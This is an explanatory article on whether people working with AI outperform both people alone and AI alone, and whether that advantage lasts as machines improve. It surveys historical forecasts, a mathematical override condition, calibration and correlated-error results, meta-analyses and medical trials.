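# Can Augmented Humans Keep Up with Advanced AI? The Hybrid Advantage and the Technological Ceiling

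## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

Human augmentation is any means of extending a person's mental abilities, from software to implants to changes in the brain itself. A long-standing forecast holds that people integrated with machines will outperform both people alone and machines alone until technology reaches a ceiling. If the forecast is right, people could keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI) by joining with it, at least for a while. No one person originated the idea. A psychologist, a science-fiction writer, a magazine blogger and the head of an AI company have each proposed a version since 1960, and they disagree about what happens in the end.

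The forecast is that a hybrid, meaning a person and a machine working as one system, outperforms either one alone, and that it keeps this lead until some ceiling. A single short experiment can test the first claim but not the second, because the machines keep changing.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

It is easy to show that a machine helps someone and then conclude that the two belong together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pull these two ideas apart. Synergy means that the hybrid performs better than the person alone and better than the machine alone. The weaker standard, human uplift, asks only that the hybrid perform better than the person alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues call this "human augmentation", but that phrase also covers the enhancement of people in general.)

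One experiment they discuss, in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, shows how much the two standards can differ. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who could see the AI's predictions 69%. Human uplift was therefore large, at 14 percentage points, but synergy was minus 4 points because the hybrid was less accurate than the AI alone. The AI alone would have been the better choice for catching fakes, but a report that omitted its 73% would have made the hybrid look like a success.

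*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts the same distinction into probabilities. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's own answer, A the machine's answer and F the final answer that comes out of their interaction. Synergy requires both of these:

- Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X)
- Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X)

Meeting only the top line counts as human uplift. The hotel review result meets the top line (0.69 against 0.55) but not the bottom one (0.69 against 0.73).

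Testing the forecast requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls for all three measurements but notes that some outcomes have no machine-alone score. When the outcome is how much a student learns, for example, a gain with AI can show uplift but not synergy. Researchers often skip the machine-alone measurement even where they could take it. In *AutoAnalysis*, an automated survey that updates as new studies appear, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone. Only 171 included a score for the AI alone, so more than nine in ten don't show whether the hybrid outperformed the AI alone.

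Uplift still matters, even though it is a separate question from whether people can keep up with machines. A hospital or a court may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, and it then needs to know whether the machine helps that person do better.

### Ways of joining a person to a machine

The most familiar kind of integration is a tool on a screen. The person reads its output and types into it, and nothing about the person changes. More than 95% of the hybrids in the 2024 analysis worked this way, with a person receiving the algorithm's output and then making the final decision.

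A brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or does both, would shorten that link. Biological enhancement, such as genetic selection or editing, changes only the person, so it doesn't create a hybrid by itself, but it could make that person a stronger partner. The most radical proposal is whole-brain emulation, or mind uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. The word "hybrid" fits emulation less neatly, because an emulated person is already software and the boundary between person and machine would depend partly on how someone wrote the code.

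Each of these methods has its own human-side ceiling, a limit on how far it can raise the person's own contribution, so "people merge with machines" covers several proposals with different limits. Reaching one method's limit may be a reason to switch to another. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models such a switch. In its simulations, implants improve cognition in the early stages, but past a certain threshold further gains require brain organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. This is a model, and connecting organoids and implants to a working human brain remains a problem for future research.

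### What "until a ceiling is reached" could mean

Two other ceilings matter for the forecast. The task ceiling is the best possible performance on a task, such as perfect play in a game. The machine ceiling is the highest capability machines can reach, given physics, mathematics and resources. People who say that hybrids will lead "until a ceiling" seldom say which one they mean, and the forecast differs greatly between them.

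The claim may refer to a task ceiling, meaning the best possible performance at a task. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult, a computer and the two of them together will all draw every game against a perfect opponent, so the hybrid loses its lead. This solved-task reading is the mildest outcome for people, because they tie with the machine rather than lose to it. But it applies only where a best possible performance exists and somebody can reach it. Games fit this reading best, and chess is the usual example. It is much harder to say what perfect performance would be in running a company or doing medical research.

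On the stall reading, machines stop improving while people still have something to add, so the hybrid keeps its lead for as long as the stall lasts, possibly forever. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described how a stall might happen. Most experts at a 1992 workshop thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude short. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further progress. Computers would become very powerful but never "wake up". This outcome would suit hybrids very well, though Vinge thought it would also be the end of progress.

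The overtaking reading is the bleakest for people. Machines rise so far that the human part of the hybrid adds nothing, or gets in the way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this a mathematical form. The model compares the expected losses (roughly, the cost of errors) of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together, as the AI's capability τ rises. It also tracks how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. People in the model suffer from correlation neglect: they treat overlapping evidence as though it were independent, and so count some of it twice. Where the overlap is mild, there are two regimes:

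- Below a threshold τ_auto, the pair has the smallest loss of the three. The model calls this complementarity.
- Above τ_auto, the AI alone has the smallest loss. The model calls this automation.

In this model, the person gains from the AI's help (human uplift) on both sides of the threshold. But synergy disappears past the threshold, because the person's mistakes in combining the evidence do more harm as the AI's own judgement improves.

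On the overtaking reading, "ceiling" is the wrong word, because machines may still be improving quickly when the hybrid's lead ends. For any given task, there may be a crossover point, a level of machine capability beyond which a person adds nothing. Hybrids keep their lead if the machine ceiling lies below that point. Otherwise they lose it, unless everyone reaches the task ceiling first. Augmentation matters because a more capable person might raise the crossover point, though only as far as the human-side ceiling allows.

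### From Licklider's interim to the "centaur phase"

The best-known early version came from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he wanted to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He had kept track of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. Licklider argued that machines could do these chores better, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. He acknowledged that one person's record was a poor sample.

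In his summary, Licklider claims only that the partnership will think much more effectively than "man alone", which is human uplift. He makes the stronger claim in a passage about the future, where he predicts a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human, and he conceded the distant future to machines alone, partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. For the length of the interim, he borrowed an estimate from an Air Force study group, which did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, a range so wide that it is hard to see what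 could have refuted the prediction by now.

So one of the founding documents of the hybrid idea already contains the idea that machines could overtake humans. Licklider also defined partnership more strictly than later writers. He excluded systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not, leaving people to do the remaining tasks. Such a system would meet the modern definition of synergy if it worked better with the people than without them.

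In 1993, Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: AI, large computer networks together with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He proposed, among other projects, letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Vinge's argument is about which route would reach greater-than-human intelligence first, and it does not imply that an amplified person would stay ahead of a machine that arrived later by another route.

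Munkittrick (2011) makes the most optimistic version of the claim in *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, a post on a *Discover* magazine blog. He was responding to a dispute over whether an AI could set off a takeoff, a runaway process in which each AI builds a better one. He argued that both sides had forgotten about people. He likened human and machine intelligence to the two hemispheres of a brain, with computers supplying calculation, data analysis and recall, and people supplying abstraction, invention and imagination. Better interfaces would gradually join the two until neither the person nor an observer could tell where one ended and the other began. He called this end point the "Cybernetic Singularity". As evidence that the combination wins, he cited Advanced Chess, in which human players use computers during the game.

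Munkittrick gave several reasons to think that this would prevent a separate AI takeoff. The blending would be gradual, so no augmented person would get far ahead of the others. A human being would remain at the centre, able to make ethical decisions. And there would be little point in building machines to do what people already do well. His argument depends mostly on the last reason, because a laboratory could build a self-improving machine while millions of people slowly merged with their devices, and only a lack of motive would stop it. That looked more plausible in 2011, when Munkittrick could write that computers were not yet able to do any form of "right-brain" thinking, though he asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. It looks less plausible now, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for their 2026 survey, generative AI alone and people alone performed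 about equally well at creating things, which is the kind of work he had reserved for people.

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) expect many transitions, at different times in different fields, rather than one great transition. They divide the history of each field into as many as three stages.

| Period | Who performs best | Their examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | People clearly outperform AI, which at some point begins to help a little | Research on aligning AI with human aims; high-level decisions in organisations |
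| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams outperform both unaided people and AI alone | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | AI outperforms people, and teams do about as well as AI alone | Chess, go, shogi |

The middle stage, or hybrid period, exists because humans and AI are comparably powerful but have different strengths and weaknesses. Kulveit and Hadshar allow that some fields might jump straight from the human period to the AI period, some might pass through the hybrid period very briefly, and some might never reach the AI period. The last possibility is consistent with the stall reading. The AI period covers the other two endings, in which teams could match the machine either because everyone plays perfectly or because the person has stopped contributing. The post describes the human contribution in that period as "negligible to negative".

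A commenter on the post suggests another way to tell the periods apart, based on how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the hybrid period, it should be split between people and AI, and both should still get some even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. This test is harder for people to pass than synergy, because a person could improve a machine's performance a little and still fail if spending the same money on more computing power would improve it more.

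The borders may also be less clear than the table suggests. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* argues from the record of chess that the human contribution need not vanish as machines improve, because where it adds value can change. On this view, a field can pass through several forms of partnership, and a person who is no longer useful for one part of the work may still be useful for another.

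Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now makes a similar forecast with a shorter timeline. He has described software engineering as being in a "centaur phase", according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026). The term, which refers to the half-human, half-horse of Greek myth, again draws on chess and suggests that an engineer working with an AI agent may for now do better than either alone. Like Licklider, Amodei expects machines to eventually outpace even the best human-led teams. But Licklider allowed for anything up to 500 years, while Amodei thinks the phase may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years.

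## Why should a human with a machine beat either alone, and when does that fail?

The case for hybrids rests on the dominance argument. A person working with a machine can accept all its answers and score exactly what the machine would score alone. If the person improves even one of those answers and accepts the rest, the pair does better than the machine. The person can also ignore the machine, so the pair never has to do worse than the person alone. The pair should therefore at worst match its better member, and any useful contribution from the weaker one should produce synergy. The argument assumes no limit on how good the machine may become.

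Yet in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, hybrids on average did worse than the better of their two members, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must often be false. The first is that deferring takes no time or money, but a person spends both on reading and weighing an answer, even one they end up accepting. The second is that the person knows when to defer. Someone who is right in the one case in a thousand where the machine is wrong can help only by picking out that case, and if they can't find it, they would do better to accept all the machine's answers. The third is that the person's errors differ from the machine's, because a person who gets the same questions wrong can't correct the machine's answers.

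A person who always follows the machine avoids these problems but only does as well as the machine alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this leaves open why a person should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. To improve on the machine's results, the person has to overrule it in the right cases.

### The override condition

Suppose a machine answers a set of questions and gets a share *a* of them right. A person looks at each answer and either keeps it or changes it. Let *r* be the chance that the person fixes a wrong answer, and *w* the chance that the person spoils a right one. The pair's accuracy is then

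a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

Here a(1 − w) is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, and (1 − a)r is the share that the person repaired. Subtracting *a* gives the pair's gain over the machine alone, (1 − a)r − aw. The pair gains only if

(1 − a)r > aw

Even a perfect checker, who fixes every error and introduces none, can raise accuracy by only 1 − a, the machine's error rate.

Suppose a person checking a machine's answers fixes 40% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the pair scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84, four points better than the machine alone. If the machine is right 98% of the time, the pair scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 0.94, which is four points worse than the machine alone. The pair does worse because 1,000 answers now contain only 20 errors, of which the person fixes 8, and 980 right answers,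 of which the person spoils 49. To break even, the person could spoil only about 0.8% of the right answers, or one in 120.

Setting the gain to zero gives the crossover point for this person on this task:

a = r / (r + w)

With *r* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.05, the crossover comes at an accuracy of about 89%. It depends only on the ratio of *r* to *w*. This person fixes errors at eight times the rate at which they spoil right answers, but would need a ratio of 49 to keep up with a machine that is right 98% of the time, and 999 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. A better interface, a drug or an implant would therefore postpone the crossover only to the extent that it raised this ratio.

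*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that revise existing answers. Reitich treats it as bookkeeping rather than theory. It holds exactly for any set of answers marked right or wrong before and after revision, whoever did the revising.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports measurements close to the worked example. In the study, 29 language models reviewed their own answers without new evidence. Two of them, both from Meta's Llama family, each corrected 35% of their errors. The smaller one, working on school maths problems, also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had started at only 17%. The larger one, answering yes-or-no questions about short texts, changed just 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell 1.1 points because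 it had started at 89% and had few errors to correct.

So far *r* has stayed fixed while the machine improved. It may well fall, because improvement tends to remove the machine's easy errors and leave the ones a person would also find hard. The table shows what happens if *r* drops from 0.4 to 0.1 as the machine improves, with *w* still at 0.05. The values of *r* are illustrative.

| Machine alone | Pair, if r stays at 0.4 | Pair, if r falls | Highest w that breaks even, if r falls |
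|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.840 (r = 0.4) | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.885 (r = 0.3) | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.923 | 0.913 (r = 0.2) | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 0.939 | 0.933 (r = 0.1) | 0.2% |

The fall in *r* barely changes the pair's score at 98%, since there are so few errors left to fix. But the person can now spoil only about one right answer in 490 before the pair does worse than the machine alone.

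Some evidence suggests that the remaining errors get harder to catch. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared language models of different sizes and separated errors that vary when someone repeats the question from errors that a model makes every time. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. Anyone who looks for errors by checking whether answers change will miss the consistent ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes an "error depth hypothesis" that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction. Both papers study how software catches errors, so they are only indirect evidence about what people would miss.

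A sensible person would overrule a 98% accurate machine less often than an 80% accurate one. This lowers *w*, but it also lowers *r* unless the person can tell which overrides to give up.

### Knowing when to defer

Reitich revisits an experiment that shows the value of this knowledge. Huang and colleagues had asked the language model GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school maths problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. In another version, the procedure used the true answers to identify GPT-4's mistakes, and GPT-4 reworked only those. The score then rose to 195, because GPT-4 could no longer spoil a correct answer and every mistake it fixed raised the score.

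People doing real work have no answer key, so they have to rely on their own confidence and the machine's. Ideally, both are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which either gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out that way. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that even calibration doesn't ensure that a fixed rule for combining their probabilities into a yes or a no will work well. The only rules guaranteed never to be less accurate than the *worse* member are ones that essentially always follow the same member. In some settings, averaging the probabilities is less accurate than either member alone, and so is going with whoever is more confident.

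This is surprising, because both members know how reliable they are. A small example, constructed the same way as in the proof, shows what goes wrong. A doctor and a machine each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, and the pair goes with whichever is more confident.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Pair's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 20% | Healthy (wrong) |
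| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | Healthy |
| 3 | Ill | 20% | 60% | Healthy (wrong) |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | Healthy |

The doctor and the machine are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor says "60%" about five patients, three of whom are ill, and "20%" about fifteen, three of whom are ill. The same is true of the machine. Each alone gets 29 of the 34 patients right, but together they get 28, because the rule misses every ill patient. The machine's "20%" is accurate across the fifteen patients who receive it, but all of those the doctor rates at "60%" are ill. A member's confidence can therefore be right on average but badly wrong once the other member's opinion is taken into account.

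The theorem allows one kind of collaboration, in which one member makes all the decisions and the other steps in only when completely certain. If the doctor decides in the example but the machine may overrule whenever its estimate is exactly 0%, the pair gets 31 patients right and beats both members. Peng and colleagues describe this as putting one member in charge of catching the other's obvious errors. Under the override condition, it works because a checker who steps in only when certain has a *w* of zero, so any *r* above zero is a gain. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee. People also feel certain about things that are false, and when they are checking a 98% accurate machine, even a few such cases can cancel the benefit.

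The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions scored as right or wrong, and it concerns what a rule can *guarantee* when nobody knows anything except the probabilities, so it doesn't show that pairs usually fail. Peng and colleagues note that when estimates are scored by squared error instead, plain averaging never does worse than the worse member of the pair. Past records help even more. In the example, each combination of estimates belongs to only one kind of patient, so a hospital that had recorded both opinions and the outcomes could get all 34 right.

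The records have to show some kind of case on which the member that is weaker overall does better. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates two earlier results by Donahue and colleagues. Combining a person and an algorithm cannot beat both if each one's error rate is the same across all kinds of case, or if one is at least as good as the other on every kind.

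Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people and an AI checked facts more accurately together than either did alone. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI that judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. It was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 test sentences, while the majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and evidence but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict and the AI's confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, so the division of labour may need to change over time.

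The same approach did much less on a wider range of questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public on general knowledge, long texts, hard science and spotting deception. The AI scored 68.9%, people 49.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%, a gain too small for a study of that size to confirm. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a hybrid that always chose the right one of the two would have scored about 78%. The actual hybrid missed almost all of that gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers didn't solve the problem either. On questions where the AI was unsure, this raised people's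 accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance, when it was wrong. Specialists might have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### Making different mistakes

Good judgement about when to defer doesn't help if the person and the machine get the same questions wrong. Suppose the machine gets 10% of questions wrong and the person 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of questions, which leaves 8% where the person could correct the machine. But if the person's errors include all of the machine's, both are wrong on 10% and the person can't correct any of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to one AI checking another. The rate of shared errors can't exceed the better checker's error rate, and it falls below the independent level only if the two tend to fail on different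 questions. If a pair can only choose between its two answers, the overlap in errors therefore caps *r*. In this example, the cap falls from 0.8 when the errors are independent to zero when the person's errors include all of the machine's.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured the overlap. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees and had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. They then used a statistical model to estimate the correlation between the judgements of any two classifiers. It was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. At least four of the five networks misclassified some pictures that all six human judges recognised with high confidence, and the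 reverse also happened.

Steyvers and colleagues set a harder test than synergy by requiring a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, the obvious alternatives. Mixed pairs often passed even when one member was less accurate, but only if the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow band. With a larger difference, two of the more accurate kind did better than a mixed pair. Lower correlation between human and machine judgements would widen the band, but by the paper's calculations it would still be limited even if the judgements were uncorrelated. So a person who falls too far behind a machine in accuracy won't be its best partner just by being different.

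They also found that asking people whether their confidence is low, medium or high is an easy way to improve a mixed pair's results. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs scored 74.8% when the model used both members' confidence and corrected for their habitual errors, and 63.6% when it did neither.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reused these pictures to compare 4,000 pairings of a person with a network. Pairs with a low correlation between their errors gained 4.2% on average over their better member. Pairs with a high correlation gained 0.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. The contrast between the two groups is useful, but the exact dividing line deserves little weight because it comes from a formula that is an approximation for classifiers that do little better than guessing.

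All of this describes one moment, but the forecast depends more on whether people and machines grow more alike as machines improve. Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021) argue in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* that they do, and call this the accuracy-correlation effect. As an algorithm's data come to cover more of what people use to make a prediction, the algorithm becomes more accurate and its predictions move closer to theirs. The best weight to put on the human forecast then shrinks, and in typical cases people add little. Hong and colleagues still expect people to contribute something, because a pandemic or a housing crash can make past data misleading, and because people can look for information that the algorithm lacks. But their case for a large human contribution depends on whether someone can foresee when the algorithm will fail, which is again the problem of knowing when to defer, in the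 cases where it is hardest.

Overlap also determines whether the pair beats the AI alone in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the model in which people count overlapping evidence twice. Under its formulas, a pair with no overlap beats the AI however capable the AI becomes, as in the dominance argument. But if the model's overlap parameter is just 0.1, the AI does better alone once its information is about six times as precise as the person's, leaving aside what both knew beforehand. At 0.5, it only needs to be 1.6 times as precise.

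Machines are becoming more like one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and it was stronger between models from the same developer. Neither paper compared models with people. If anything, their results strengthen the case for hybrids, because a second machine that makes the same mistakes as the first is a poor checker, and a person who doesn't make them becomes harder to replace.

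However, people and models may not make usefully different errors just because they are different in kind. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) worked out how a person's errors and a model's errors must be related for the pair to outperform either alone, then tested those conditions on real forecasting questions. Current models did not meet the conditions by default, and prompts designed to make them err in the opposite direction from people had little effect.

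Larger groups run into a similar limit. In *Balancing Humans and Machines*, Zou, Liu and colleagues modelled groups of several people and several image classifiers with roughly equal skill. Accuracy rose with group size, then levelled off at a point that depended on how much the members' errors differed. On one task, the best group of five had two people and three machines, and adding machines without adding people could eventually make the group less accurate.

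### Reaching answers that neither had

Most of these results assume that the person and the AI each start with a finished answer, which leaves only the question of whose answer to use or how to blend them. Guo and colleagues state that their limits do not apply to a dialogue that produces new answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise allows that a person and an AI who exchange information may settle on an option that neither proposed at the start.

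This could matter a great deal because it gives the pair a chance to correct answers that both got wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and people had the right answer to fewer than a third of those. No rule for choosing between the two answers could have corrected the rest. A conversation might, if the person notices a flaw in the machine's reasoning without knowing the answer, and the machine then finds the right answer. The override condition still holds, since *r* counts every wrong answer that ends up right, regardless of how the pair corrected it. But *r* is no longer capped by what the person could have answered alone.

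Exchanging reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as an experiment with two language models shows. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model the same 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama got 83.8% right and Mistral 34.6%. When Mistral read Llama's worked solutions before solving the problems, it got 85.2%, slightly better than Llama alone. When the order was reversed and Llama read Mistral's solutions first, Llama's score fell to 67.4%.

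People and AI can also split up a problem instead of choosing between finished answers. Xu and colleagues had the AI break the questions it was least sure of into parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on questions about deception. On the deception questions, the AI had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the speaker was being deceptive.

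Some researchers are trying to build safeguards into how people and AI exchange answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI revises it. The AI must rarely remove the right answer if the person included it, and must often add it if the person missed it. These two requirements are limits on *w* and *r* with the roles reversed, and the resulting sets outperformed those that the person or the AI produced alone. However, a set is easier to get right than a single answer, because someone still has to choose from it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the two requirements to repeated exchanges. There, people change what they propose in response to the AI, so error rates measured on people who had not yet seen its replies are no longer reliable.

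Dialogue may help most on tasks with no answer key, such as choosing a research question or designing an experiment. The limit of 1 − a has no clear meaning there, because nobody can say what share of the possible quality the machine has already reached. But a machine can also discuss a problem with another machine, so a person is the better partner only if they contribute information or ideas that the second machine would not.

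## What have tests of people working with AI found?

Experiments that score a person alone, a machine alone and the two together have mostly found that the hybrid beats the person but not the machine. The usual starting point is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that reported all three scores and enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

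The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The average hybrid had a g of −0.23 against the better of its two members. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average hybrid at about the 41st percentile of the better member's scores. The plausible range for g was −0.39 to −0.07, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The average hybrid had a g of +0.64 against people alone, which puts it at about the 74th percentile of unaided people.

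The figure for human uplift may be somewhat too high, because the data showed signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI had helped people. The data showed no such signs for the shortfall in synergy, and a bias towards publishing successes would have made that shortfall look smaller.

### Where hybrids gained and where they lost

The average result differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, hybrids did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, hybrids did better (g = +0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and the gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work requires some insight but also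 a lot of routine work, which a machine can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

Relative skill mattered even more. Hybrids beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The experiments that included the fake hotel reviews show this contrast well because participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the hybrid 90%. On the hotel reviews, people alone were much less accurate than the AI, and the hybrid was also less accurate than the AI.

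Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation fits the override condition just as well: people who are better at identifying birds can correct more of the AI's mistakes.

This result matters most for the forecast because, if machines overtake people at one task after another, those tasks will move from the group where hybrids gained to the group where they lost. However, Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments and did not follow any single task as its AI improved.

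The meta-analysis also left out some situations in which hybrids might do well. It required scores for the person and the machine working alone, so it excluded tasks that one of them can't do alone. Most experiments also counted all errors equally, but in radiology or bail decisions, a person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth including if they prevent a few disastrous mistakes.

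### Do newer systems change the picture?

The systems in the 2024 analysis are now old, because the search for studies ended in June 2023. Most were not generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hoped generative AI would suit collaboration better, because people can draft, edit and redraft with it. Their automated survey of October 2026 tests this on an almost entirely different set of experiments.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 survey |
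|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Hybrid against people alone | g = +0.64 | g = +0.53 |
| Hybrid against the better member | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better member | 370 | 171 |

The plausible ranges for the two shortfalls overlap, so the table doesn't show that hybrids have got worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 unusual experiments from the 54 that measured synergy, the newer shortfall shrank to −0.20. But generative AI has so far not produced synergy on average. The survey includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones.

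### Doctors with a strong assistant

Several medical studies have compared people working alone, people working with a language model, and the model working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases. The doctors were randomly assigned to use either the usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

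Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a redesign using the same cases and 70 other doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, then write a comparison marking where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed and criticising each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after the AI's reply. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not reliably different from either hybrid's score. The redesign produced clear human uplift, where Goh and colleagues had found almost none, and brought doctors close to GPT-4's level, but it did not produce synergy.

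The order of work also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the doctor went first. An AI that has already read the doctor's answer tends to repeat it, so the two share more of the same errors, and synergy depends on their errors being different.

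Both trials used versions of GPT-4. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical safety test in *First, do NOHARM* and later added a trial of a much newer model. In April 2026, 101 American generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans modestly, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone.

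The transcripts help explain why. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left out good recommendations it had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's contributions. So the doctors knew things that the model had missed. The scoring probably favours combined plans, though, because most of the severe errors on the test were omissions, and longer plans tend to leave out less. The result is also hypothetical, since no doctor actually combined the plans this way.

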